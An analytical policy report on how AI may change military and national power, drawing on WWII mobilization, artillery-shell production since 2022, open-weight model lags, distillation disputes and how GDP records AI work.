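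### AI in planning and command since 2024

Planning software is now much faster than in 1990. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the program ARTIV gathers the data for an airlift plan in five to ten minutes. Its developers left out generative AI, which needs a lot of data and computing power, and they avoided needless precision because military operations are never very precise. A country may therefore be able to make large gains in logistics without the best AI models.

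The Maven Smart System uses AI to combine data from many sensors and help military staff choose targets. In a 2024 study, Emelia Probasco reports that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in exercises to do targeting work comparable to that of about 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq War. That is a hundredfold gain in output per person, but only in one kind of staff work. Better sensors and communications since 2003 probably account for some of it. A corps with 200 missiles that finds 1,000 targets a day instead of 200 can choose better targets, but it still cannot hit more than 200.

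Plans made faster can also be worse. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, software took several seconds to produce ten possible courses of action, while human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three. Officials said not all of the software's plans were workable. If officers have to check each plan carefully, the time saved depends more on how long the checking takes than on how fast the software is.

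The Pentagon is also reorganizing to suit the technology, with plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. A single command could reduce duplicate work and spread useful tactics faster. But the Transportation Command's early years suggest that the new command's effect will depend on how much authority the Army, Navy and Air Force give up.

### How AI could change which resources matter

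*National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a major technology changes what a country's other assets are worth. Railroads, for example, raised the value of the raw materials for steel. The paper therefore considers it a mistake to look only at how much AI improves existing capabilities, for instance by making aircraft 10 percent faster. Before World War II, Germany gained more from motor vehicles and radios than other countries did because it changed how its forces fought.

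CSET raises the possibility that the records an authoritarian state collects on its own people could become a military asset if they help train useful AI systems. But records of shoppers and commuters may be of little use for guiding drones or repairing tanks. The general point still matters for measuring power, because two countries could keep the same GDP, army and factories while AI made one country's assets more useful and the other's less so.

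Pruet and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could affect state power. It could change states' ability to use or deter force, partly by speeding up military science. It could make new resources essential, especially computing. It could also change how well governments understand their rivals, for example by inferring secrets from public information.

Computing power alone does not seem to have transformed national power so far. In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues estimated that AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They suggest that AI may not yet be capable enough to transform national power, or that people have not learned to use it well, as happened when factories first installed electric motors. Former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, whom they interviewed, favors the second explanation and compares a military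 that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut."

The paper proposes two measures that would give a government more information about this kind of capacity than GDP does. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is how long it takes for a country's computing to become available after its government decides to use it for a national purpose.

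Suppose one country can supply 10 units of computing a day but needs 60 days to mobilize them, while its rival can supply only 3 units a day but needs 5 days. The first country will not catch up in total computing supplied until about day 84, and in a month-long crisis it will supply nothing. OpenAI sells AI, so its staff have an interest in persuading governments that computing is a source of national power, but Knorr drew the same distinction between having factories and being able to mobilize them.

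Pruet and colleagues also argue that better planning could bring sudden advantages. Some military moves look good at first and turn out badly only several decisions later. For example, an army might send all its fuel by the shortest route and find five decisions later that the enemy can cut off the supply by destroying one bridge. A planner who looks four decisions ahead will miss this danger, so a small improvement that lets the planner look five ahead can matter a great deal.

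Extra computing may add less foresight than this suggests. If each decision has three options and the software checks every combination, each further step triples the work, so ten times as much computing lets it look only about two steps further. Software that ignores unpromising options can look further, but a longer forecast is also more likely to contain an error. If each step has a 90 percent chance of being correct, a six-step forecast will be entirely correct only about half the time.

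## How long conversion takes and how long a technical lead lasts

In 1941 the American economy was more than two and a half times as large as Germany's, but the United States spent only a little over half as much as Germany on its military. In 1943 it spent about twice as much. Comparing GDP would therefore have given a badly wrong picture of the balance of force in 1941, and a much more accurate one two years later.

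The five views disagree partly because they assume contests of different lengths. Economic size matters most in wars that last for years, as the world wars did. In a war that lasts weeks, a country fights with the weapons and ammunition it already has, plus any technical lead it can use before the enemy catches up. Whether AI adds to a country's power therefore depends on how long it takes to turn a new ability into force, and on how soon its rivals have the same ability.

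### How fast the great powers mobilized

*World War II* (Harrison, 2019) gives each great power's military burden by year, as a percentage of GDP. The Soviet figures use constant prices because wartime price changes make the current-price figures misleading.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
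| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 |

The Soviet Union made the largest two-year shift, 44 percentage points between 1940 and 1942, while fighting off an invasion. Harrison puts the largest two-year shift at 38 points for Britain, 31 or 32 for the United States and 29 for Germany. Japan managed 43 points, but only between 1942 and 1944, when it was already losing.

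The American percentages understate the change because GDP was also growing quickly. In 1990 prices, military spending rose almost fivefold, from about $120 billion in 1941 to about $590 billion in 1943. But the United States had started from very little. *Industrial Mobilization* describes soldiers on maneuvers in 1939 and 1940 using broomsticks for rifles and trucks for tanks. War production peaked in late 1943, three and a half years after President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft in May 1940.

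Part of that delay was political. The United States did not enter the war until December 1941, and a government that felt more threatened might have started sooner. The rest was mostly construction time. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), a study of American aircraft plants, finds that money spent on buildings became usable floor space about nine months later. The country also needed many buildings. According to the Army's official history, cited by the Independent Institute, the war plants added in the three years to 1943 equaled half of all investment in manufacturing facilities over the previous two decades.

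### Willow Run, from contract to full output

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, was one of the most ambitious of these projects. In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the San Diego factory where Consolidated Aircraft was making the B-24, a four-engine bomber. He thought Consolidated built each plane the way a tailor fits a suit. Sorensen proposed a plant that would build bombers the way Ford built cars, at one an hour.

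| Event | Date | Months since the first contract |
|---|---|---|
| First government contract, for parts | February 1941 | 0 |
| Construction begins | April 1941 | 2 |
| First complete bomber | September 1942 | 19 |
| About one bomber per working hour | April 1944 | 38 |

Ford put up the building quickly, but making bombers in it was much harder. Its engineers had to redraw Consolidated's plans because workers in San Diego had been adjusting parts by hand until they fitted. The steel dies that stamped Ford's parts were fast but expensive to change, and the Army kept asking for changes as it learned from combat. Ford also struggled to keep workers at a site almost an hour's drive from Detroit, with little housing nearby and gasoline rationed. In one month it hired 2,900 people and lost 3,100. By the end of 1942 it had finished fewer than 60 bombers, and critics were questioning whether the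 plant would work.

The Army eventually agreed to accept standard aircraft and modify them at separate centers, and Ford moved some of the work to other factories where labor was easier to find. In April 1944 the plant made about 450 bombers. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *gearing up victory* gives the rate as one bomber every hour, day and night, which would be 720 a month, but the actual peak was closer to one for every hour the plant was open.

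Willow Run eventually built more than 8,600 B-24s, nearly half of all those made. It was a success in a war that lasted until 1945. If the war had been decided in 1942, the plant would have taken steel, machine tools and workers and contributed almost nothing.

### The feasibility dispute

Because new plants took so long, American officials had to work out how much they could sensibly order in the meantime. The War Production Board's planning committee did this work. The economist Robert Nathan chaired the committee, and Simon Kuznets led its research on the production program. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) describes how they used the new national accounts to test the military's plans.

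The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) show that in February 1942 the committee expected a national income of $105 to $110 billion that year, from which the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction. Plans had totaled $35 billion in December 1941, but by February extra orders for ships, new factories and aid to allies had raised them to $47 billion.

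By October the target for 1943 was $97 billion, including work left over from 1942, while Kuznets put the limit at about $75 billion. He treated the targets for aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies as fixed. Those totaled about $49 billion, which left $26 billion for everything else, mainly the ground army and new construction, whose targets added up to $48 billion.

Counts of materials supported the same conclusion. Stacy May, the Board's director of statistics, expected copper supplies to fall 26 percent short and aluminum supplies 14 percent. Another committee member, Fred Searls, warned that particular shortages were worse than any overall figure could show, because an average mixes scarce goods with plentiful ones. The national accounts could show that the whole program was too big, but the planners needed physical counts to tell which parts would fail first.

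Ordering too much can reduce what an army gets. If factories have enough steel for 100 tanks and start 150, many will be unfinished when the army needs them. New factories make this worse at first because they use steel and machine tools long before they produce anything.

General Brehon Somervell, the Army's head of supply, rejected the analysis. According to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book on the dispute, he called the data unreliable and wanted the report "carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men." The War Production Board nevertheless resolved on October 13 that the program could not be achieved, and then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff which deliveries could wait until 1944. The following month the chiefs cut the 1943 program to about $80 billion.

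The review presents the delay of the invasion of France from 1943 to 1944 as the economists' main conclusion. But the economists probably did not decide the date, because the Allies had chosen in July 1942 to land in North Africa first, which already made a 1943 invasion unlikely.

The economists' forecasts for aircraft production were too low over four years and too high over one. Ilzetzki notes that Nathan and Kuznets doubted that the country could reach Roosevelt's original goal of 50,000 planes, yet American plants built about twice that number in 1944 alone. In October 1942, the committee doubted that the country could build more than 112,000 planes in 1943, and actual production was about 86,000.

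### Whether better planning would have saved time

The dispute also led to the Controlled Materials Plan, a new system for allocating materials. Until then, officials had given each contract a priority rating, and since nobody wanted to be blamed for a delay, they gave the top rating to almost everything. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) says a top rating became merely a "hunting license" for materials. The plan replaced these ratings with rations of steel, copper and aluminum. Each branch of the military received a fixed amount and divided it among its contractors, who passed ration numbers down to their suppliers.

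Many historians credit the plan with rescuing war production, which rose from a little over $30 billion of munitions in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late to deserve the credit. It began as a trial in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when the United States was close to cutting back munitions production. In their view, weapons were slow to appear because plants take time to build, and much of the coordination happened through ordinary markets.

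The dates support them, although the cuts of late 1942 may have prevented some waste before the rationing began. If they are right, AI that allocated materials perfectly would have shortened the American mobilization by less than the usual account implies, because most of the wait was for construction.

### How aircraft plants learned

Factories also became much more efficient during the war. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had reported in 1936 that the labor needed for each plane fell by about 20 percent whenever the total number built doubled. By that rule, the thousandth plane takes about a ninth of the labor of the first.

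Economists have often treated such patterns as proof that practice raises productivity. Ilzetzki points out that rising productivity could instead have led to more orders, since the military preferred plants that were already improving. To separate the two explanations, he uses changes in military strategy. When the armed forces wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, bomber plants received more orders whether or not they were doing well.

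He finds that orders did raise productivity. For each additional 1 percent of demand, a plant's output from the same labor and floor space rose by about a third of a percent. A plant that had to make 10 percent more planes could therefore get about 3 percent from higher productivity, and needed about 6.5 percent more labor and floor space for the rest.

In the year after demand rose, productivity gains were 60 to 100 percent larger at plants that were already close to full capacity than at plants with room to spare. The plants near capacity were more likely to move from hand work to production lines, sent more work to subcontractors, and were better at keeping absenteeism down. Managers had known about production lines for decades, but orders before the war had been too small and irregular to justify the cost.

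Part of a country's wartime capacity therefore doesn't appear in its peacetime GDP or in a list of its factories. It is unclear how much of this hidden capacity exists today. The American aircraft industry of 1940 was young and built planes largely by hand, so it could make a large one-time improvement. A modern shell factory already has a production line, so it may have less room to improve.

### When an economy can work around a shortage

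The economist Mancur Olson thought planners worried too much about bottlenecks. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he argued that no single good is essential, because a country that loses one can usually achieve the same end another way. Before World War I, Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat, and in 1917 Germany tried to starve it with submarines. British farmers plowed up pasture to grow grain and potatoes, which feed far more people per acre than livestock. Millers turned more of each grain into flour, and brewers got less barley. People ate less well, but they did not starve.

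Olson saw the same thing in the American bombing of Germany's ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in 1943. Almost every machine needs bearings, but the Germans drew on stocks, bought bearings from Sweden and redesigned equipment to use fewer of them. After the war, an American survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

Suppose an input makes up 1 percent of an industry's costs and its supply falls by 20 percent. If firms can easily use something else, output falls by only about 0.2 percent. If they have no substitute, output falls by the full 20 percent. Olson's examples are closer to the first case, while calculations based on an input-output table use the second.

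Substitution takes time, however, and it takes longer for some inputs than for others. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, are hard to replace because firms need machine tools to make more of them. Kuznets expected some types to be so scarce in 1942 that meeting that year's needs would take more than two years. Car makers could use some of their machines for war production, but a machine built to bore engine cylinders could not shape a propeller.

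Advanced chips pose a similar problem. By 2023 China could make fairly advanced smartphone chips without the best chipmaking machines, by using older machines and more steps. This method costs more and spoils more chips. A country can also use a larger number of weaker chips if it has the electricity. Both substitutes work, but a new chip plant takes years to build and bring to full production.

Skilled labor falls somewhere between bread and machine tools. A production line splits a job into simple ones that new workers can learn quickly, but somebody still has to design the line and make its tools. Landon-Lane and Rockoff, drawing on the files of the Controlled Materials Plan's designer, suggest that the plan started late partly because the government could not find enough people with experience controlling materials. AI might replace some of those planners, but it would be much less help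 with toolmaking until robots could do that work.

Olson's argument supports GDP as a measure of power in long wars, when a large and varied economy has time to adapt. In the first months of a war, it is often safer to assume that a missing part won't be replaced.

### Artillery shells since 2022

The expansion of Western shell production since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a more recent measure of speed. The table compares plans with results for NATO's 155 mm shell.

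| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | From 14,000 a month in early 2022 to 100,000 a month by October 2025 | About 40,000 a month in mid-2025, with the goal moved to 2026 |
| European Union | Send Ukraine a million shells in the year to March 2024 | About half by March 2024, and the full million around the end of that year |
| Rheinmetall plant in Unterlüß, Germany | Begin building in February 2024 and reach 350,000 a year in 2027 | Opened in August 2025 |

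The United States could afford the shells. At $4,000 each, 100,000 a month would cost $4.8 billion a year, less than 0.02 percent of American GDP. But companies had hesitated to build plants without long-term orders, which governments were slow to sign. Explosives also limited production, because the United States had not made TNT since the 1980s, and the plant it ordered in November 2024 is not due to open until 2028.

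These countries were not at war and did not order firms to drop other work, so they could probably have moved faster in an emergency. Even so, the Rheinmetall plant is on nearly the same timetable as Willow Run. Ford finished its first bomber there 19 months after its contract and reached full output after 38 months. Rheinmetall opened its plant 18 months after breaking ground and plans to reach full output about three years after it started.

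Ukraine's drone makers have been far quicker. In December 2023 the government set a goal of making a million drones in 2024. By the government's count, the industry made more than two million, partly because its small workshops did not have to wait for a large plant to be built.

### How long AI leads last

The best public evidence on how fast AI abilities spread comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Once someone releases an open-weight model with a given ability, nearly every government can have it.

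*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by taking its score on a general index of AI ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

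These lags grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The major releases Raschka lists, going back to 2024, were about two to six months behind at launch.

Leads in hacking appear to be longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model was about as capable as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The range is wide because the gap differed between tests, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed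 models that were four months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older.

All these figures depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, which would make their models look closer to the leaders than they are.

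The lead between governments could be longer or shorter than any of these numbers. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models first, and Anthropic's November results on cryptography came from models it had not released. If the US government can use such a model four months before the public, its lead over a country that relies on open-weight models grows from three months to seven. China's government could also use a Chinese model before its weights are public, which would shorten the US lead. A rival also needs chips to run the models it downloads, so it can catch up in model quality and still run far fewer copies.

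### The dispute over distillation

How long leads will last depends partly on how followers have been catching up. One way is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale."

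American companies could lengthen their lead by detecting and blocking distillation if it is the main reason for the small gap, but this would achieve little if Chinese companies are catching up mostly through their own research. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

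Moonshot says that its earlier model, Kimi K3, improved because of original changes to its architecture. In the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) says that K3.1 Pro arrived after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation, and treats this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to copying.

This is a fair point against the strongest version of the accusation, but it does not rule out copying. Moonshot could have collected answers before the defenses improved, and a company can copy answers and still invent a better architecture. The timing does suggest that copying was not the only reason for Moonshot's progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in late October with about the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, so Moonshot had little time to collect that model's answers, train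 on them and test the result.

The surest defense is to keep the best model private, at the cost of the income from selling it.

### What a lead of a few months can cover

Suppose that one country gains a new ability three months before its rival. If both then take equally long to turn it into weapons, the leader will have the weapons three months earlier, whether they take a week or ten years to make. But countries convert at different speeds:

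Head start in usable force = lead in AI + rival's conversion time − leader's conversion time

If the leader needs 36 months to build a munitions plant and the rival needs 30, a three-month lead in AI becomes a three-month disadvantage (3 + 30 − 36 = −3). The longer a weapon takes to make, the smaller the proportional difference in speed needed to cancel a given lead. The last column of the table shows how much less time a rival would have to take than the leader to cancel the lead. The conversion times are rough estimates based on the cases above and earlier ones, such as the DART planner.

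| Output | Time to reach useful quantities | Saving that cancels a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on software | Days to weeks | None is large enough |
| Planning tools | Two weeks to six months | At least 50% |
| Drones | Six months to a year | 25–50% |
| Munitions | Two to four years | 6–13% |
| Warships | Five to ten years | 3–5% |

Software is the clearest case in which a lead of a few months could bring usable power. Since hacking leads seem to last about six months, a country might find and use many flaws before its rival had comparable tools. It could also repair its own systems first, and AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. But publishing a repair can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users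 had received the update.

A few months could also be enough for planning tools, provided the armed forces are willing to use them. Engineers installed DART in about two weeks, but the government took nine years to create a single transport command. A short lead in drone guidance software could matter a great deal to a country with a large fleet to install it on, while a country with no drone industry would spend the whole lead looking for motors and batteries.

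For munitions and ships, a lead of a few months in AI matters much less than existing factories. A rival with idle production lines or busy shipyards can easily cut 10 percent from the time needed. During World War II, American yards learned to build a simple cargo ship in about six weeks, but only after two years of constant orders. A modern destroyer is far more complicated, and the yard needs workers who have built one before.

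A sustained technical lead is more useful than a one-time head start, but mainly in software. A country that stayed three months ahead for years could keep finding new flaws in a rival's software as the rival fixed old ones. In shipbuilding, the same lead would get each improvement into the fleet only three months sooner.

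## How much of AI's work appears in GDP

A government that wants to know how much AI has strengthened a rival might start with the rival's economic statistics. If the American figures are a guide, it would find a construction boom and large chip imports, but only part of the work that the finished data centers do.

### How statisticians record AI

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces AI through the US national accounts. The table draws mainly on this paper, but the last row comes from Brookings' *Counting AI*.

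| Activity | Effect on measured GDP |
|---|---|
| A company builds a data center | Adds to investment |
| It imports chips for the data center | Investment and imports rise equally, so GDP stays the same |
| A person pays for a chatbot | Adds to consumption |
| A foreign firm rents computing from a US data center | Adds to exports |
| A carmaker buys AI services for its staff | None directly, because the service is an intermediate input |
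| A person uses a free chatbot | None |
| An AI company trains a model | Adds to research investment |
| A company builds AI tools for its own use | Mostly counts as an operating cost |

If a data center costs $1 billion and $750 million of that goes on imported equipment, it adds $250 million to GDP. Statisticians count the full $1 billion as investment and then subtract the $750 million as imports, so buying the equipment adds nothing to GDP even though the country has all the chips.

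Like a baker's flour, AI that a company buys affects GDP only if it changes what the company produces. Suppose a carmaker replaces $10 million of office wages with $2 million of AI services and sells the same cars at the same prices. Wages fall by $10 million, the AI company's income rises by $2 million and the carmaker's profit rises by $8 million. GDP therefore stays the same, even though the office workers are now free to join the army or make artillery shells.

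Research inside AI laboratories, which could matter most to a technical lead, is especially hard to see in GDP. When statisticians treat a company's own AI as an investment, they often value it at cost. Brookings points out that if a company makes its model twice as useful at no extra cost, measured output does not change.

Counting free services would raise GDP modestly. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, valued free content at what it costs to provide. Including the part that consumers use would have raised annual American growth by 0.22 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. Their estimate covers everything from television to company websites, but they think AI probably explains the increase after 2022.

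### When the price of AI work falls

Suppose households spend $100 billion a year on AI. The price of a unit of AI work then falls by 90 percent, and they use five times as much. They now spend $50 billion, so the AI industry's sales have halved although it does five times the work. Use would have to rise more than tenfold for spending to increase.

Statisticians correct for this with a price index. If the index shows the full 90 percent fall, they divide $50 billion by 0.1 and get $500 billion, correctly showing a fivefold rise in output. If the index shows a fall of only 30 percent, they get $71 billion and conclude that AI output dropped by 29 percent. An error that large is plausible. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) reports that official statisticians treat price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year as extreme, even for fast-moving products such as semiconductors.

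Statisticians track computer prices by estimating each year what a machine with the same features would cost. This estimated price fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, according to Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), although few people in 2018 would have wanted a 2005 computer.

Korinek and McKelvey applied a similar method to AI. They tracked the price of the cheapest model at each level of test performance and found that the price of a given amount of text fell by about 97 percent a year. Because models also wrote longer answers each year, the price of an answer fell less, by about 94 percent a year, to roughly a sixteenth of the previous year's price. American spending on AI computing rose about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. Together, these changes imply that the amount of AI work, adjusted for quality, rose about 39-fold a year.

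New abilities are harder to include in a price index because they have no earlier price for comparison. Korinek and McKelvey add each new top level of performance to their index the month after it appears, so they capture later price cuts but miss the jump in ability. Official statisticians have had the same trouble with other new products. A 1999 study by the economist Jerry Hausman found that leaving out cell phones made the official index of American telephone prices rise about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast.

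Quality can also improve without any sale that shows what the improvement is worth, as when a software company adds AI features to a program and keeps the price the same. But test scores may exaggerate improvements in useful work. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the gains they measured would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of them had passed into final products. They present these figures as upper limits, and the true figures are probably much lower.

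### Why a very productive industry can shrink

Even with a perfect price index, GDP would not track the amount of AI work, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending when they calculate real GDP growth. The table extends the earlier example to a $10 trillion economy in which the price of AI work falls by 90 percent every year, use rises fivefold every year and nothing else changes. It uses the American method, which averages results based on old and new prices.

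| | AI work done | Spending on AI ($ billion) | Real GDP growth due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100 | |
| Year 1 | 5 | 50 | 2.2% |
| Year 2 | 25 | 25 | 1.1% |
| Year 3 | 125 | 12.5 | 0.6% |

AI work grows at the same rate every year, but its contribution to GDP growth halves because people spend less and less on it. This is reasonable if GDP is meant to measure what buyers value, since the hundredth AI answer of the day may be worth very little to a household. It may be worth far more to an intelligence agency looking for flaws in a rival's software, and the same data centers could serve either one.

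Farming is the classic case of a sector whose share of the economy shrank because it became so productive. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* notes that agriculture's share of American employment fell from 43 percent in 1860 to 1.2 percent in 2015. Producing food in America now takes few workers, and food takes up a small part of most budgets. A country that can feed itself this easily is easier to mobilize, as in the world wars, so farming's small share of the economy is a sign of strength.

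Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that this problem goes beyond measurement. In his example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. As people get all the food they want, they spend a larger share of their money on music. When food is half of spending, GDP grows by 3 percent a year, and when it is a tenth, GDP grows by 1.4 percent. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, yet GDP grows more slowly.

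The same could happen if machines did all the work. Robots that could build more robots might make GDP grow extremely fast. But they would also invent new products, and measured growth might barely rise if people spent most of their money on products whose output was still growing slowly. Trammell thinks growth is about as likely to peak above ten times today's rate as below it. He sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, keeps it below that level. If everything is automated and no such limit applies, his middle range for peak growth is from ten times to a trillion times today's rate.

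In Trammell's example of food and string quartets, food output still grows by 5 percent a year after GDP growth has slowed to 1.4 percent. A government at war could feed just as many soldiers despite the slowdown, and its army would have little use for string quartets. Tracking particular goods, as Binder does by counting physical output, is therefore more useful than GDP for measuring power.

### What the figures show so far

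In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate how much the data center boom has raised American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that, and he finds that the spending raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Including the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6 percent. These figures leave out any productivity gains, and he calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large."

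Imports also explain why earlier estimates were so much higher. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's calculation that data centers and information technology accounted for nearly all growth in early 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports, which Furman had not done, and found that technology investment accounted for about a fifth of growth in the first nine months of that year. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that imports of chips and similar goods still held growth down in the third quarter of 2026, when investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent.

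Even less of AI's work appears in productivity figures. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of efficiency, adjusted for how hard people and equipment are worked, that grew by just 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

Forecasts for the next decade or so differ widely. The White House chapter lists estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu, the bank Goldman Sachs, and Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements. Conversable Economist reports the OECD's range for seven rich countries, and 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, gives Furman's forecast. The table converts all the forecasts to extra growth per year. The OECD's and Furman's figures are for output per hour or per worker, and the rest are for GDP.

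| Forecast | Extra growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1–0.2 |
| OECD, slow adoption | 0.2–0.4 |
| Goldman Sachs | 0.7 |
| Furman | 1.0 |
| OECD, fast adoption | Up to 1.3 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 1.8–3.8 |

Jones and Tonetti also expect growth to speed up only slowly, because of the tasks people still have to do, which they call "weak links."

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on GDP. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds only small effects on productivity so far. But it also cites evidence that models become about three times as efficient each year and can complete increasingly long programming tasks. It mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Nobody buys a proof, so it adds little to GDP beyond the cost of producing it.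 The same is true of the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies have found and kept secret.

### In defense of GDP

Economists had similar worries about the internet. In *GDP as a Measure of Economic Well-being*, Dynan and Sheiner (2018) note that most studies found measurement errors too small to explain much of the slowdown in productivity growth since the early 2000s. Korinek and McKelvey accept this and do not claim that errors in measuring AI change the overall figures much today. They expect AI to become different from earlier technologies, which still needed people to use them, limiting how much output could go unmeasured. That argument depends on AI replacing workers on a large scale, which it has not yet done.

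Revenue also reaches GDP fairly quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, with running costs of about $0.2 million. A fully used data center could therefore earn back its cost in about a year. They infer that sales of AI services could soon add as much to GDP as construction has. That inference is less certain because they have no data on how much of the output goes to final users. The part that other companies buy adds to GDP only if those companies produce more.

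So far, spending on AI has also risen, unlike in the example where it halves. Prices have fallen very fast, but use has grown even faster.

GDP is also better at comparing countries than at tracking technology over time. Trammell agrees that, in any given year, countries with higher GDP are usually more prosperous, because they can afford more of whatever is available. This matters because a yardstick of power has to compare rivals at the same moment. The comparison becomes less reliable if one country has AI that others cannot buy.

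Large-scale weapons production would show up clearly in GDP, as it did in the American national accounts during World War II, but cheap weapons are easier to overlook. If a drone cost $1,000, a million of them would cost $1 billion, or about 0.003 percent of American GDP, so an analyst would have to count the drones rather than rely on GDP.

Some of what GDP omits hardly matters for power. Counting the free recipes and holiday plans that chatbots write would make GDP a better measure of welfare, but these services don't make an army stronger. Imported chips matter more. Buying them adds nothing to GDP, but a government can use them for codebreaking as soon as they are running. Leaving them out does reflect one real weakness, since the country may be unable to replace them in a war.

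GDP can even fall when an army becomes more capable. Nakamura and colleagues note that statisticians measure most government output by what it costs to produce. Exercises with Maven suggest that an army may be able to replace most of its targeting staff with AI. If it did, measured government output would fall unless the software cost as much as the wages it saved.

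## What each view implies for the governance of AI

A government that distrusts GDP has to decide what to measure instead and which uses of AI to restrict. Both decisions depend on which of the five views it accepts, because the views differ on which part of the economy power comes from.

### What each view would have governments watch

If total output decides who has power, governments should track how widely each economy uses AI and focus mainly on spreading it faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3 percent of people in the countries studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the leaders, while the United States came 24th. However, the estimate does not measure how much each person uses AI, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an engineer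 who uses AI all day. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, 27 percent did not use AI and only 7 percent used it significantly. Firms most often blamed a lack of skills. Policy based on this view would therefore include training, government purchases from new firms and strict enforcement of competition law.

Those who emphasize surplus would ask how much of AI's income and computing power the state could direct. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. To draw on these resources, the US government would have to rent the computing power, tax the companies' profits or requisition the machines.

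A company's nationality does not determine who can direct it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but finds only one on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, it finds one position held by the country's companies and four on its territory. A government can more easily give orders to a local head office or seize machines on its own soil, but neither connection guarantees control. Governments that take this view would write emergency rules in advance, specifying which computing the state may claim and at what price.

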